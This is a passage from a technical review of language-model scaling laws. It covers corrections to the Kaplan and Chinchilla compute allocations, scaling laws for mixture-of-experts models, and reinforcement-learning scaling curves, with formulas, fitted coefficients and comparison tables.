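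The final correction concerns the batch, the group of tokens a model processes between updates to its parameters. With the 2020 batch of about 524,000 tokens, the best small models received only a few hundred updates. Tuning the batch size, the learning rate and one optimizer setting for each model size brought the exponent to 0.5 without learning-rate decay. Decay lowered the loss but hardly changed the best division of compute.

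Pearce and Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached the embedding problem by calculation. If a model's width and depth grow in proportion, the parameters outside the embeddings, N, grow as the cube of the width. The embeddings grow only in proportion to the width, so the total is

N_total = N + ω × N^(1/3)

Fitting this to the Chinchilla models gave ω ≈ 47,500. By this formula, embeddings make up half of a model with 10 million other parameters but under 5% of one with a billion. Pearce and Song assumed the 2022 law was true, simulated 20 models across the size range of the 2020 study, and counted compute without embeddings. This gave an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78, although the 2022 law has one near 0.5. Five small models that they trained showed the same effect, with an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

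The two studies disagree about how much the embeddings matter. Pearce and Song reproduced the exponent of 0.73 from embeddings and small scale alone, whereas Porian and colleagues also needed the long warm-up. Pearce and Song trained models with fewer than 5 million parameters, where embeddings outweigh everything else. Porian and colleagues used about a thousand times more compute, roughly matching the 2020 study, so their account of the errors is probably more accurate. All of these errors shrink as models grow. Many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of the models in the 2022 analysis had more than 500 million.

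### A mistake in the Chinchilla fit

The 2022 paper had a numerical error of its own. Its fitted formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although its other two methods supported 20 and Chinchilla itself used 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, traced the cause. The team, from the research organisation Epoch AI, recovered 245 of the more than 400 training runs from a published chart. They read model size and compute from the position of each point and loss from its colour, then fitted the formula again:

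Original: L = 1.693 + 406.4 / N^0.339 + 410.7 / D^0.285

Corrected: L = 1.817 + 482.0 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

The DeepMind team's fitting program had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of summing them, which made the result so small that the program stopped before it had found the best values. The early stop also explains an implausibly narrow margin of error. The 2022 paper put the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455, and Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed the mistake. The paper's main text also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

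The corrected formula gives an exponent for model size of 0.513, with a standard error of about 0.02, and a best ratio of around 20 tokens per parameter, which agrees with the other two methods. The correction also changes the compute exponent from 0.155 to 0.178. Because the losses were read from colours, they are precise only to about 0.01. The team also dropped five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, whose losses were up to 70% higher than those of other runs with similar compute. The formula fits models trained on so little data badly, which affects any estimate of how much performance was lost by following the 2020 rule.

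### The cost of the wrong rule

Gundlach and colleagues derived a formula for this cost. It begins with a budget C, divided as the 2020 rule prescribes:

N = 3.6 × 10^−6 × C^0.73 and D = 4.6 × 10^4 × C^0.27

The 2022 law, with its original rounded constants, then gives the loss L that this division would reach. A run with the best division would reach the same loss with compute of only

C_best = 5.4 × 10^19 / (L − 1.69)^6.5

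The cost multiplier M is the ratio of C to C_best:

M(C) = 1.85 × 10^−20 × C × (28,738 / C^0.2482 + 20.34 / C^0.0756)^6.512

The bracket contains the reducible loss, whose first term comes from limited model size and second from limited data. At 10^22 FLOP, the 2020 rule prescribes about 41 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens. The size term is then 0.10 and the data term 0.44, so the total loss is 2.23. The best division would reach the same loss with 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP, so M is 3.4.

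| Budget (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter, 2020 rule | M, original constants | M, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 10^22 | 1 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| 10^24 | 0.1 | 17.6 | 7.8 |

The last column repeats the calculation with the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues. Correcting the fit more than halves the estimated waste at 10^24 FLOP. Both figures in that row are uncertain, because 0.1 tokens per parameter is well within the range where the formula fits badly. Gundlach and colleagues also give a simpler power law for large budgets. It ignores the size term and yields only about 9.5 at 10^24 FLOP, so the full formula is safer.

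The correction also changes part of their account of progress since LSTMs. At their 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the gain from abandoning the 2020 rule falls from 3.7 to about 2.4, and the share they credit to the first transformers rises. The total gain stays the same, because they directly measured transformers that divided compute well and used the formula only to estimate how much of the gain came from abandoning the old rule.

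Developers wasted less compute than the table suggests because they did not follow the rule fully. At Gopher's compute budget, the rule would have called for a model of about 720 billion parameters trained on about 115 billion tokens. By the corrected formula, that division would have used about 6 times the necessary compute, while Gopher's actual division used about twice as much as necessary.

### The power law after the correction

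The power law relating loss to compute survived after researchers added an irreducible term and remeasured the exponent. Porian and colleagues tested whether it extrapolated. They used their fitted rules to choose the settings for a 901-million-parameter model trained with about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly three times the largest budget in the fit. Its loss of 2.943 was consistent with the predicted trend. Only the runs with tuned settings extrapolated well, so a smooth curve depends on good tuning as well as on the architecture.

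The division of compute is less stable, even after the corrections. Porian and colleagues found an exponent of 0.518 for model size on OpenWebText2, and they cite work by the developer DeepSeek that found 0.578 on the same dataset. DeepSeek attributed its result to the quality of the text, while Porian and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated some of the data. They also cite an exponent of 0.35 for simple networks without attention. An exponent near 0.5 is therefore a good estimate for dense transformers on fresh web text, but different data or a different architecture can change it. Sparse models need a separate rule because they have two sizes to choose.

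### Training past the optimum

The 20-to-1 ratio minimises the loss for a given training budget, but it does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers reduce that cost by overtraining, which means using more data per parameter than the ratio prescribes. In 2024, Porian and colleagues described the practice as increasingly common for medium-sized models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, treats it as deliberate wherever a model is far above the ratio.

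By a rough estimate from the corrected formula, a model half the optimal size can reach the same loss if overtrained on about 2.5 times as many tokens, or about 100 tokens per parameter. Training takes 26% more compute, but inference takes half as much per token. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the inference savings offset the extra training compute once the model has processed about 1.6 times as many tokens as the optimal-size model would have trained on. A model a third of the optimal size needs 2.1 times the optimal model's training compute, and one below about a seventh of the optimal size could not reach the same loss with any amount of data.

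These prices depend on a formula that researchers at Meta now dispute. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, point out that it simply adds the size and data terms, so extra tokens lower the loss by the same amount whatever the model's size. In 404 published training runs they found instead that extra tokens help a larger model more. The sum is accurate for balanced models but is off by several percent for models with far too little or far too much data. They propose raising it to a fitted power k:

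L = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^k

When k is 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. They tested both formulas on held-out runs with larger models and more data than any run in the fit. On their own set of 134 runs, the new formula cut average error from 5.2% to 0.7%. On the 404 published runs, it cut the error only from 2.5% to 2.3%, so the evidence that it extrapolates better is mixed.

The extra exponent matters most for dividing compute between model size and data. Videau and colleagues report that the two formulas' best ratios of tokens to parameters differ by a factor of up to 100 at the scale of the largest current training runs, and that their own formula follows the measured optimum more closely. The hundredfold gap is an extrapolation, because their largest test runs used less than 10^23 FLOP.

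## From dense to sparse models, 2021 to 2026

In a dense transformer, the number of parameters determines the compute per token, so a scaling law needs only one variable for size. One variable is not enough for a mixture of experts, because a developer can add parameters with almost no extra compute. The first detailed scaling law for sparse transformers led to a forecast that their advantage over dense models would disappear at about a trillion active parameters. Two years later, another team varied training length as well as model size and concluded that the advantage grows with scale.

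### How a sparse layer routes a token

Each transformer block has an attention layer and a feed-forward layer, which processes each position in the text separately. The feed-forward layer multiplies the token's vector by a matrix that expands it, usually to four times its width, then applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix that shrinks it back. If the vector has width d, the attention layer has about 4d² parameters and the feed-forward layer about 8d².

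In a sparse model, the experts are alternative versions of the feed-forward layer. Each token goes through four steps:

1. The router multiplies the token's vector by a small matrix, which gives one score per expert.
2. The layer picks the experts with the highest scores, often just one or two.
3. A softmax turns the scores into weights.
4. The chosen experts process the vector, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its weight.

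The choice in step 2 is all or nothing, so training cannot adjust it gradually. Instead, training adjusts the weights in step 4. If an expert's output helped, training raises its weight and therefore its score, which makes the router more likely to choose it for similar tokens. Routers tend to overload a few experts, so most designs include a way to balance the load. On a large cluster, each expert usually has memory for a limited number of tokens, and any tokens above the limit skip the layer.

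With 64 full-size experts and one expert per token, a block holds 4d² + 64 × 8d² = 516d² parameters but uses only 12d² of them for any token. The total is 43 times the active number.

A scaling law based only on active parameters predicts the same loss for a model with 8 experts as for one with 64, although the two reach different losses with about the same training compute. A law based only on total parameters predicts the same loss for the 64-expert model as for a dense model that needs 43 times as much compute per token.

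Shazeer and colleagues introduced this kind of layer to language modelling in 2017, before the transformer, by placing it between stacked LSTM layers. They suspected that a router needed to send each token to at least two experts to learn well. Other teams moved the layer into transformers in 2018 and 2020. The Switch Transformer, published in January 2021, used only one expert per token and changed how the parameters were initialised to make training more stable. At that point, researchers still knew little about how the layer scaled.

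### The first law and its predicted cutoff

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues at DeepMind trained 168 models for *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022). They started with six dense transformers of 15 million to 1.3 billion parameters and made versions of each with 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 experts in every other feed-forward layer. They did this with three kinds of router. The first learned scores while an algorithm kept the load even. The second learned by reinforcement, with the probability of the correct next token as its reward. The third divided the token's ID number by the number of experts and used the remainder. They trained every model on 130 billion tokens.

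The team first checked the dense models against the earlier law. When they fitted total loss with no irreducible term, the exponent for parameters was 0.078, close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues had measured at another laboratory, on different data and with a different tokenizer.

For the sparse models, the simplest guess was a separate power law in the number of experts, with the same exponent at every model size. The data ruled this out. With the load-balanced router, doubling the number of experts lowered the loss by about 2.4% in the smallest model but only 1.3% in the largest. Clark and colleagues therefore added a term in which the two variables multiply:

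log L = a log N + b log m + c log N log m + d

N is the number of active parameters, m is the number of experts and the logarithms are to base 10. The law is bilinear: the logarithm of the loss is linear in either log N or log m when the other is fixed. The full version also replaces m with an adjusted count that levels off when there are very many experts. For the load-balanced router, the extra term cut the error in the logarithm of the loss on held-out models from 0.0080 to 0.0060, and the levelling off cut it to 0.0058.

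The predicted cutoff follows from this formula. At a fixed model size, the slope of the line in log m is b + c log N. It starts out negative, so more experts mean a lower loss, but c is positive, so the slope gets closer to zero as the model grows. It reaches zero when

log N = −b / c = 0.108 / 0.009 = 12

According to the formula, adding experts would not help beyond 10^12 active parameters. Clark and colleagues report a limit of 937 billion from the unrounded coefficients, and limits of 85 billion and 83 billion for the other two routers.

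These forecasts are very sensitive to small errors. Rounding the coefficients to −0.126 and 0.012 lowers the cutoff for the router trained by reinforcement from 85 billion to 32 billion. For the router that uses ID numbers, rounding them to −0.136 and 0.012 raises it from 83 billion to 215 billion. Clark and colleagues noted that a change of 0.01 in b would have moved the cutoff for the router trained by reinforcement to 9 billion. They also trained one sparse model with 7 billion active parameters, several times larger than any in the fit, and it still clearly outperformed a dense model of the same size.

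Training length mattered more than these errors. Clark and colleagues warned that the cutoffs were "highly dependent on the number of tokens seen" and expected them to rise with longer training. Training on 130 billion tokens gave the smallest models about 8,700 tokens per active parameter and the largest 100. A model at the predicted cutoff would have had 0.14, while the Chinchilla rule recommends about 20 for dense models. The forecast therefore applied to a badly undertrained model that few developers would choose to build.

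An experiment in the same paper gave some evidence for this. The team trained some of the smallest models for four times as long. The loss fell by 0.05 without routing and by 0.07 with 512 experts, so the sparse model benefited more from the extra data.

The paper also introduced the effective parameter count, which puts sparse and dense models on one scale. A sparse model's effective parameter count is the size of the dense model with the same loss. A model with 110 million active parameters and 32 experts matched a dense model of 370 million parameters on the validation text, which implies that it needed 3.4 times less compute at equal training length. On two other text collections the equivalent dense sizes were 284 million and 535 million, so the reduction in compute also depended on the text. Measured by effective parameters, all the models followed a single power law.

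### Longer training and smaller experts

*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, February 2024) dropped two assumptions in the earlier work. It varied the training length from 16 billion to 130 billion tokens, and it let experts be smaller than the feed-forward layer they replaced.

The second variable, granularity (G), is the width of the original feed-forward layer divided by the width of one expert. At a granularity of 8, each of 64 full-size experts is split into 8 smaller ones, and the router sends every token to 8 of the resulting 512 experts instead of 1 of the original 64. The total and active parameter counts stay the same apart from a larger router, but the number of possible expert selections for each token rises from 64 to about 10^17.

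The team ran more than 100 experiments with 3 million to 85 million active parameters and 64 times as many feed-forward parameters as a dense model. They fitted the Chinchilla formula with an extra term for granularity:

L = E + (g / G^γ + A) / N^α + B / D^β

N is now the total number of non-embedding parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the irreducible loss. For dense models, the granularity term drops out, leaving the standard formula.

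| Fitted value | Sparse models | Dense models |
|---|---|---|
| A (size coefficient) | 18.1 | 16.3 |
| α (size exponent) | 0.115 | 0.126 |
| B (data coefficient) | 30.8 | 26.7 |
| β (data exponent) | 0.147 | 0.127 |
| g (granularity coefficient) | 2.1 | none |
| γ (granularity exponent) | 0.58 | none |
| E (irreducible loss) | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The dense model improves more with each extra parameter, since it uses all its parameters on every token, while the sparse model improves more with extra data. The irreducible loss is the same for both because the team estimated it from the sparse runs and reused it for the dense ones, arguing that it is a property of the data.

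The paper compares the two designs using the best model size, training length and granularity for each compute budget. At 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, the best sparse model has 1 billion active parameters, trains on 29 billion tokens and reaches a loss of 2.49. According to the dense coefficients in the table, a dense model would need about 3.7 billion parameters and 162 billion tokens to match that loss. This would take 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, 19 times as much compute. The paper reports that sparse models need 20 times less compute at 10^20 FLOP, rising to more than 40 times less above 10^25 FLOP.

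The new law therefore predicted that the advantage of sparse models keeps growing with scale rather than ending at a certain size. But the evidence for the larger savings is weak. The largest runs used about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, so the estimate at 10^20 is a fivefold extrapolation and the one at 10^25 is 500,000-fold. The same calculation from the rounded published coefficients gives a saving of only 28 times at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Rounding could explain most of the shortfall, because the forecast is highly sensitive to the third decimal place of the exponents.

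Krajewski and colleagues attribute the reversal to training length. They argue that sparse models need longer training to become competitive, and that when model size grows while the number of tokens stays fixed, both sparse and dense models end up so undertrained that the dense ones perform better.

But their own coefficients do not reproduce this. The sparse model's data term is lower than the dense model's for any run longer than about 1,300 tokens, so at 130 billion tokens the formula predicts a lower loss for the sparse model at every size. Like the Chinchilla formula, it adds separate terms for size and data, so it cannot represent too little data hurting a large model more than a small one. Clark and colleagues' fourfold extension of training is better evidence for the explanation than the formula is.

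### Why estimates range from 2 to 40 times

In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Ant Group measured the gain directly. Their measure, efficiency leverage, is how many times more compute a dense model needs to match a sparse one. They trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion total parameters, first tuning the learning rate, the batch size and the split between model size and data for different compute budgets.

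The gain depended mainly on the activation ratio, the share of experts that process each token. At every compute budget tested, the loss fell steadily as the ratio dropped from 100% to 0.8%. The gain also grew with the budget, which agrees with Krajewski and colleagues and contradicts the predicted cutoff.

Tian and colleagues then tested their fitted law on a larger run. Their architecture experiments had used at most 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and the law predicted a gain of more than 7 times at 10^22 FLOP for a model with about 3% of its experts active. They trained such a model, with 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters active, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, on the same trillion tokens. The dense model learned faster early on, but the final losses differed by only about 0.01. The sparse model averaged 45.5 on a set of benchmarks and the dense model 44.0. Since both trained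 on the same number of tokens, the compute saving is the ratio of their active parameters, about 7.

This extrapolation test is the best evidence for any of the published gains, though it compares only one pair of models. The dense model was trained on 164 tokens per parameter, far above the Chinchilla-optimal ratio, and the sparse model on over 1,100 per active parameter. The result therefore applies to overtrained models, and the gain could be larger or smaller between models that split compute ideally between parameters and training tokens.

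| Estimate | Share of parameters active | Gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE, as cited by Tian and colleagues | 17.5% | 2.5 | Similar performance to a dense model of 7 billion parameters |
| Clark and colleagues, 32 experts | about 9% | 3.4 | Equal loss after 130 billion tokens |
| Tian and colleagues | 4.9% | over 7 | Nearly equal loss after a trillion tokens |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 2.3% | 20 to 40 | Fitted laws, best split for each design |

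The shares for Clark et al. and Krajewski et al. assume the standard proportions of a transformer block. Much of the disagreement about the gain arises because the teams measured different things. DeepSeekMoE activates 2.8 billion of its 16 billion parameters, while the models of Krajewski et al. activate one parameter in 43. The teams also differed in budget, training length and choice of dense baseline, which adds to the spread.

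Tuning also contributes. Krajewski and colleagues used the same peak learning rate and batch size for every run, whereas Tian and colleagues found that the best batch size grows roughly as the 0.36 power of compute. At large budgets, sparse models needed much bigger batches than dense ones, because each expert learns only from the tokens the router sends to it. Fixed settings could bias the estimated gain in either direction, and they had also distorted the 2020 rule for allocating compute.

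The loss curves are so flat that small errors in loss become large errors in the gain. With the best split, the dense law of Krajewski and colleagues has a compute exponent of about 0.063. At the same budget, a gain of 2 then corresponds to a reducible loss 4% lower, a gain of 7 to one 12% lower, and a gain of 40 to one 21% lower. Tuning the dense baseline slightly better or worse could easily change a team's estimate by a factor of two.

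The two teams also seem to disagree about granularity, partly because they define it differently. Krajewski and colleagues found that finer experts always lowered the loss in the range they fitted, which went up to 16. Tian and colleagues found that the loss was lowest at around 12, which equals 24 on the earlier scale, and rose beyond that. Krajewski and colleagues also saw performance decline at 64 in a small model, and they found the problem clearest where the router had more parameters than the active experts. Their recommendation of 32 to 64 for large budgets goes beyond both the range they fitted and the best value that Tian and colleagues found.

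### Memory and hardware

Counting FLOP alone favours sparse models, because unused parameters add nothing to the count but still take up memory. Several studies have therefore compared dense and sparse models under other limits.

Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, fitted one law to both dense and sparse models from over 280 experiments, with up to 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters. Its variables are the numbers of active parameters, tokens and experts. They found that sparse models can use memory more efficiently than dense ones, contrary to the common view. One reason is that a sparse model uses less compute per token than a dense model of the same total size, so it can train for longer with the same total compute.

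*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse and dense models with the same total parameters, training compute and data. The sparse model performed better when its activation rate was in a suitable range. It needs more tokens to use up the same compute, so it reused data instead of training on additional text. The advantage of sparse models therefore does not come only from having more parameters or more data.

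The best degree of sparsity depends on whether compute or parameters are limited. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) found that larger and sparser models do better at a fixed compute budget. If the total number of parameters is fixed, the best model becomes less sparse as compute increases, because the developer can activate more of the parameters. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), from Tencent, found in 446 experiments that the best share of active parameters falls as the total number of parameters grows.

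In August 2026, Sarkar, Tang and Zha took the speed of actual hardware into account in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*. At Amazon, they trained sparse models with 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 79 billion in total. When they limited only the FLOP required for the model's arithmetic, predicted loss kept falling as sparsity increased, so the best design was always the sparsest in their range, with 98.5% of parameters inactive.

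Developers pay for time on a cluster, though, and a sparse model uses that time less efficiently. Its experts are spread across many processors, so every sparse layer has to send tokens to the processors that hold their experts and send the results back. Sarkar and colleagues built a performance model from measured processor and network speeds. On 512 processors, the configuration with the lowest predicted loss for a fixed number of FLOP took 1.7 times as long per FLOP as the least sparse configuration. Making the experts finer increased the time per FLOP even more, by a factor of 2.66 from one end of the range to the other.

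For a cluster of 32 processors running for five days, the best sparsity was below the maximum, and its predicted loss was 0.031 lower than at the sparsest setting. Training runs with up to 250 billion total parameters confirmed that designs rank differently when compared by hardware time instead of FLOP. If a dense model ran as fast as the least sparse configuration, a sevenfold saving in FLOP would be only about a fourfold saving in time. The best design also depends on the processors and network, so the result for one cluster may not apply to another.

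### Which parts of the dense law carried over

A power law in model size plus a power law in data fits sparse models about as well as dense ones when the granularity and the ratio of total to active parameters are fixed. When developers vary the architecture, they need extra variables. Clark and colleagues found that two, the compute per token and the total number of parameters, were enough to predict the loss for several ways of arranging the layers. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* uses five, and bases its claim that dense laws do not apply to sparse models on how these variables interact.

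The exponent for compute also seems to have changed little, although none of the teams set out to test this. When compute is split in the best way between model size and data, the coefficients of Krajewski and colleagues give an exponent of 0.063 for dense models and 0.065 for sparse ones. The difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the sparse fit. When they left out the fifth of the runs with the lowest loss, the sparse exponent fell to 0.063. When they used 16 times as many feed-forward parameters as a dense model, rather than 64 times as many, it rose to 0.072, though that fit used fewer and shorter runs.

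On this evidence, sparse models mainly lowered the coefficient, whereas the change from LSTMs to transformers also raised the exponent. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives some theoretical support for a mostly constant gain, identifying conditions under which extra experts mainly change the constants in the law and not the exponents. The slow growth of the gain with scale still matters for forecasts. Gundlach and colleagues treated the saving from sparse models as a constant factor of less than 3, so a gain of 7 that grows with compute would noticeably raise their estimate of progress.

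Researchers had to remeasure the best split of compute between model size and data for sparse models, but the result was close to the old one when they counted only active parameters. Tian and colleagues found that the best compute per token grows as total compute to the power 0.51 for sparse models and 0.54 for dense ones, with the rest of the growth going to more training tokens. At 10^22 FLOP, their formulas give the best sparse model 56% of the compute per token of the best dense model and 1.8 times as many training tokens. Krajewski and colleagues estimated that the best number of training tokens per active parameter falls from 29 at 1 billion active parameters to 20 at 7 billion and 8 at a trillion. The last figure is very uncertain, with resampling of the data giving a range from about 5 to 17.

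The irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited parameters and data, is the part most in doubt. Krajewski and colleagues assumed that it is the same for sparse and dense models, which is reasonable if it measures the unpredictability of the text. Sarkar and colleagues let it vary and found that it rises with sparsity. Their fitted values are about 0.50 for a dense model, 0.58 with 95% of parameters inactive and 0.62 with 98.5% inactive.

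If that floor is real, extreme sparsity adds loss that more compute cannot remove, and the advantage over dense models would eventually shrink. But their analysis shows that the data do not determine the floor's individual coefficients, because different combinations fit almost equally well. Both teams fitted their laws to models with fewer than 3 billion active parameters, where the loss is still far above any of these floors.

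## Training by reinforcement learning, 2021 to 2026

Sparse and dense models both learn to predict the next token, so researchers could compare them by their loss. In reinforcement learning, researchers instead measure the pass rate, which is the share of the model's attempts that succeed, or the reward that a player collects in a game. A law that predicts loss from compute does not predict either of these, so researchers had to look for a new functional form as well as new exponents.

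### Why pass rates scale differently from loss

The loss averages errors over many tokens, so every slight improvement lowers it, whereas a pass rate counts only whole answers. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time solves 0.6% of such problems. At 99% per step it solves 37%, and at 99.9% it solves 90%. As per-step accuracy steadily improves, the pass rate stays near zero for a long time, climbs steeply and then flattens as it approaches 100%. The pass rate also depends on which problems are chosen.

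The training method has a similar effect. Researchers who study scaling in language models mostly use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close relative, which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to one problem, often 16.
2. A checking program gives each answer a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, the correct ones score 0.75 and the others −0.25.
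4. It adjusts the parameters to make answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely.

If all 16 answers are correct, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This happens 85% of the time when the model has a 1% or 99% chance of solving the problem, and almost never when it has a 50% chance. Compute therefore produces little improvement at the start of training, the most in the middle and little near the end.

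Reinforcement learning also differs from pretraining in that the model trains on its own attempts, which change as it improves, rather than on a fixed body of text. For this reason, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) suggest in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* that reinforcement learning may follow its own laws.

### Elo and intrinsic performance in games

Researchers first ran into the problem of measurement in games. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns board games by playing against itself. The natural score for such a program is Elo, the chess rating system, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Zheng and colleagues credit Jones and a 2023 study by Neumann and Gros with finding that Elo rises predictably with training compute. Jones also found that this relationship changes predictably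 with the size of the game.

Elo ratings require opponents, so they don't work for single-player games. Agents in these games can be scored by return, the total reward collected in one game. But designers set the rewards by hand, so the return can stall or jump while an agent's skill grows steadily. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) replaced return with intrinsic performance, the least training compute needed to match a given agent. If an agent collects 20 points, and the smallest training run that reaches 20 points takes 10^15 FLOP, the agent's intrinsic performance is 10^15, however much compute its own training used.

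Intrinsic performance is a smooth measure, and Hilton and colleagues used it to work out how to divide compute. But it cannot forecast a score. The best agent that 10^17 FLOP can train has an intrinsic performance of 10^17 by definition, however many points it collects.

In an October 2026 study, Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted Elo to single-player games. They ran every trained agent on the same 1,024 game levels and treated each level as a match between each pair of agents, won by the one with the higher return. They fitted ratings to the pairwise win rates, with random play set to zero. In both games they studied, Elo rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Return extrapolated much worse, and in one game a straight line did not fit it even within the measured range.

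### Charts before laws

For language models, charts relating performance to reinforcement learning compute appeared before any published scaling law. OpenAI's September 2024 announcement of o1 included a chart in which the model's score on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. Epoch AI's May 2025 analysis, *How far can reasoning models scale*, reproduces this chart and a later one from OpenAI's announcement of o3. In the later chart, the first version of o1 used about 1/10,000 as much compute as o3 and scored around 25%.

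OpenAI's presenters did not say which compute they had plotted. Epoch AI infers that it was RL compute alone, because a model trained with a ten-thousandth of o3's total compute, including pretraining, could hardly have scored 25% on AIME. A similar chart in DeepSeek's R1 paper shows accuracy rising roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of no rigorous research on scaling laws for this kind of training.

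The charts mattered to forecasters because the pretraining laws had not predicted the improvement. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's large gains over GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, to the added stage of reinforcement learning, not to a much larger training run. A forecaster who knew only o1's total compute would have expected little improvement over GPT-4o.

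### A power law without a ceiling

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, carried the pretraining approach over almost unchanged. They trained 63 models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, by GRPO on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. They then measured the failure rate L, which is 1 minus the pass rate, on 500 problems held out from training. Their law is

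log L = b(N) − k(N) × log C

C is the RL compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and b(N) sets the starting level. For any one model this is a power law with exponent k. Pretraining laws use the same exponent for models of every size, but here the exponent grows with size towards a limit:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N_0 / N)

A model with N_0 parameters has half the maximum exponent, and one with 9N_0 parameters has 90% of it. Larger models improved more per unit of compute, but the benefit of added size shrank above 32 billion parameters. Early in training, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion-parameter one at equal compute, because a smaller model can take more training steps with the same compute.

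The team fitted the law to the models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the exponent it predicted for the 72-billion model closely matched the measured one. In a second test they fitted the early part of each model's training and forecast the rest. The law also fitted Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, though the largest reached only about 50% on the held-out problems, against 59% for the largest Qwen model. Tan and colleagues conclude that the training process, not the architecture, governs the scaling. The comparison is a weak test of that claim, because both families are dense transformers and the team trained them with the same recipe. The 72-billion model was also only 2.25 times the size of the largest model in the fit.

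Repeating data has a different effect in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. When Tan and colleagues kept the total amount of training constant but used fewer distinct problems, repeating each one up to 25 times did no visible harm. At 100 repetitions the model began to overfit. Repetition probably does little harm because the model writes new attempts each time it sees a problem.

### The S-curve and its ceiling

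Tan and colleagues' law contains nothing like an irreducible loss. With enough compute, the failure rate falls towards zero and the pass rate approaches 100%. In October 2025 Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, published evidence that the ceiling can be far lower. Their study, which researchers at Meta and several universities carried out, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the pass rate R with an S-shaped curve:

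R = R_0 + (R_max − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^b)

R_0 is the starting pass rate and R_max the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and the exponent b sets how steeply the curve climbs. In one comparison of recipes, the best had an exponent of about 2. At that value, a model makes 80% of its possible gain by twice C_mid, 94% by four times and 99% by ten times. A single reinforcement learning recipe can thus achieve most of its possible improvement within a range of compute that would barely change the pretraining loss.

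The old functional form has not disappeared entirely. Rearranging the formula gives the distance to the ceiling:

R_max − R = (R_max − R_0) / (1 + (C / C_mid)^b)

When C is much larger than C_mid, the 1 in the denominator becomes negligible and the distance to the ceiling shrinks as 1/C^b. The curve then has the same form as the standard law, a power law plus a constant, with the ceiling in place of the irreducible loss. The two laws differ in the early and middle parts of the curve, which are the parts researchers have enough compute to measure.

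Khatri and colleagues showed what this means for forecasts with one long run. They trained a dense model of 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours on mathematics problems and tested it regularly on 1,000 held-out ones. They fitted both curves to the same early part of the run:

| Part of the run in the fit (GPU-hours) | Ceiling from the power law | Ceiling from the S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 to 50,000 | 1.0 | 0.645 |
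| 5,000 to 50,000 | 0.74 | 0.645 |

The actual pass rate levelled off near 0.65. Fitting the power law gave the right ceiling only when the team used late data, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours, which is too late for a useful forecast. With a ceiling of 1.0, the power law is identical to Tan and colleagues' formula, so that formula would have badly overestimated the pass rate this run could reach. The two studies probably differ because Tan and colleagues fitted the steep part of the curve, where a straight line on logarithmic axes works well.

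The S-curve's own extrapolation tests were short. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the curve was fitted up to 50,000 GPU-hours and extended to 100,000. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger sparse model, it was fitted up to 16,000 GPU-hours and extended to 45,000. Both predictions followed the measured points closely. But results are easy to predict once a run is near its ceiling. If C_mid were 10,000 GPU-hours and b were 2, a run would have made 96% of its gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 99% by 100,000, so even a forecast of no further change would come close.

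### What sets the ceiling

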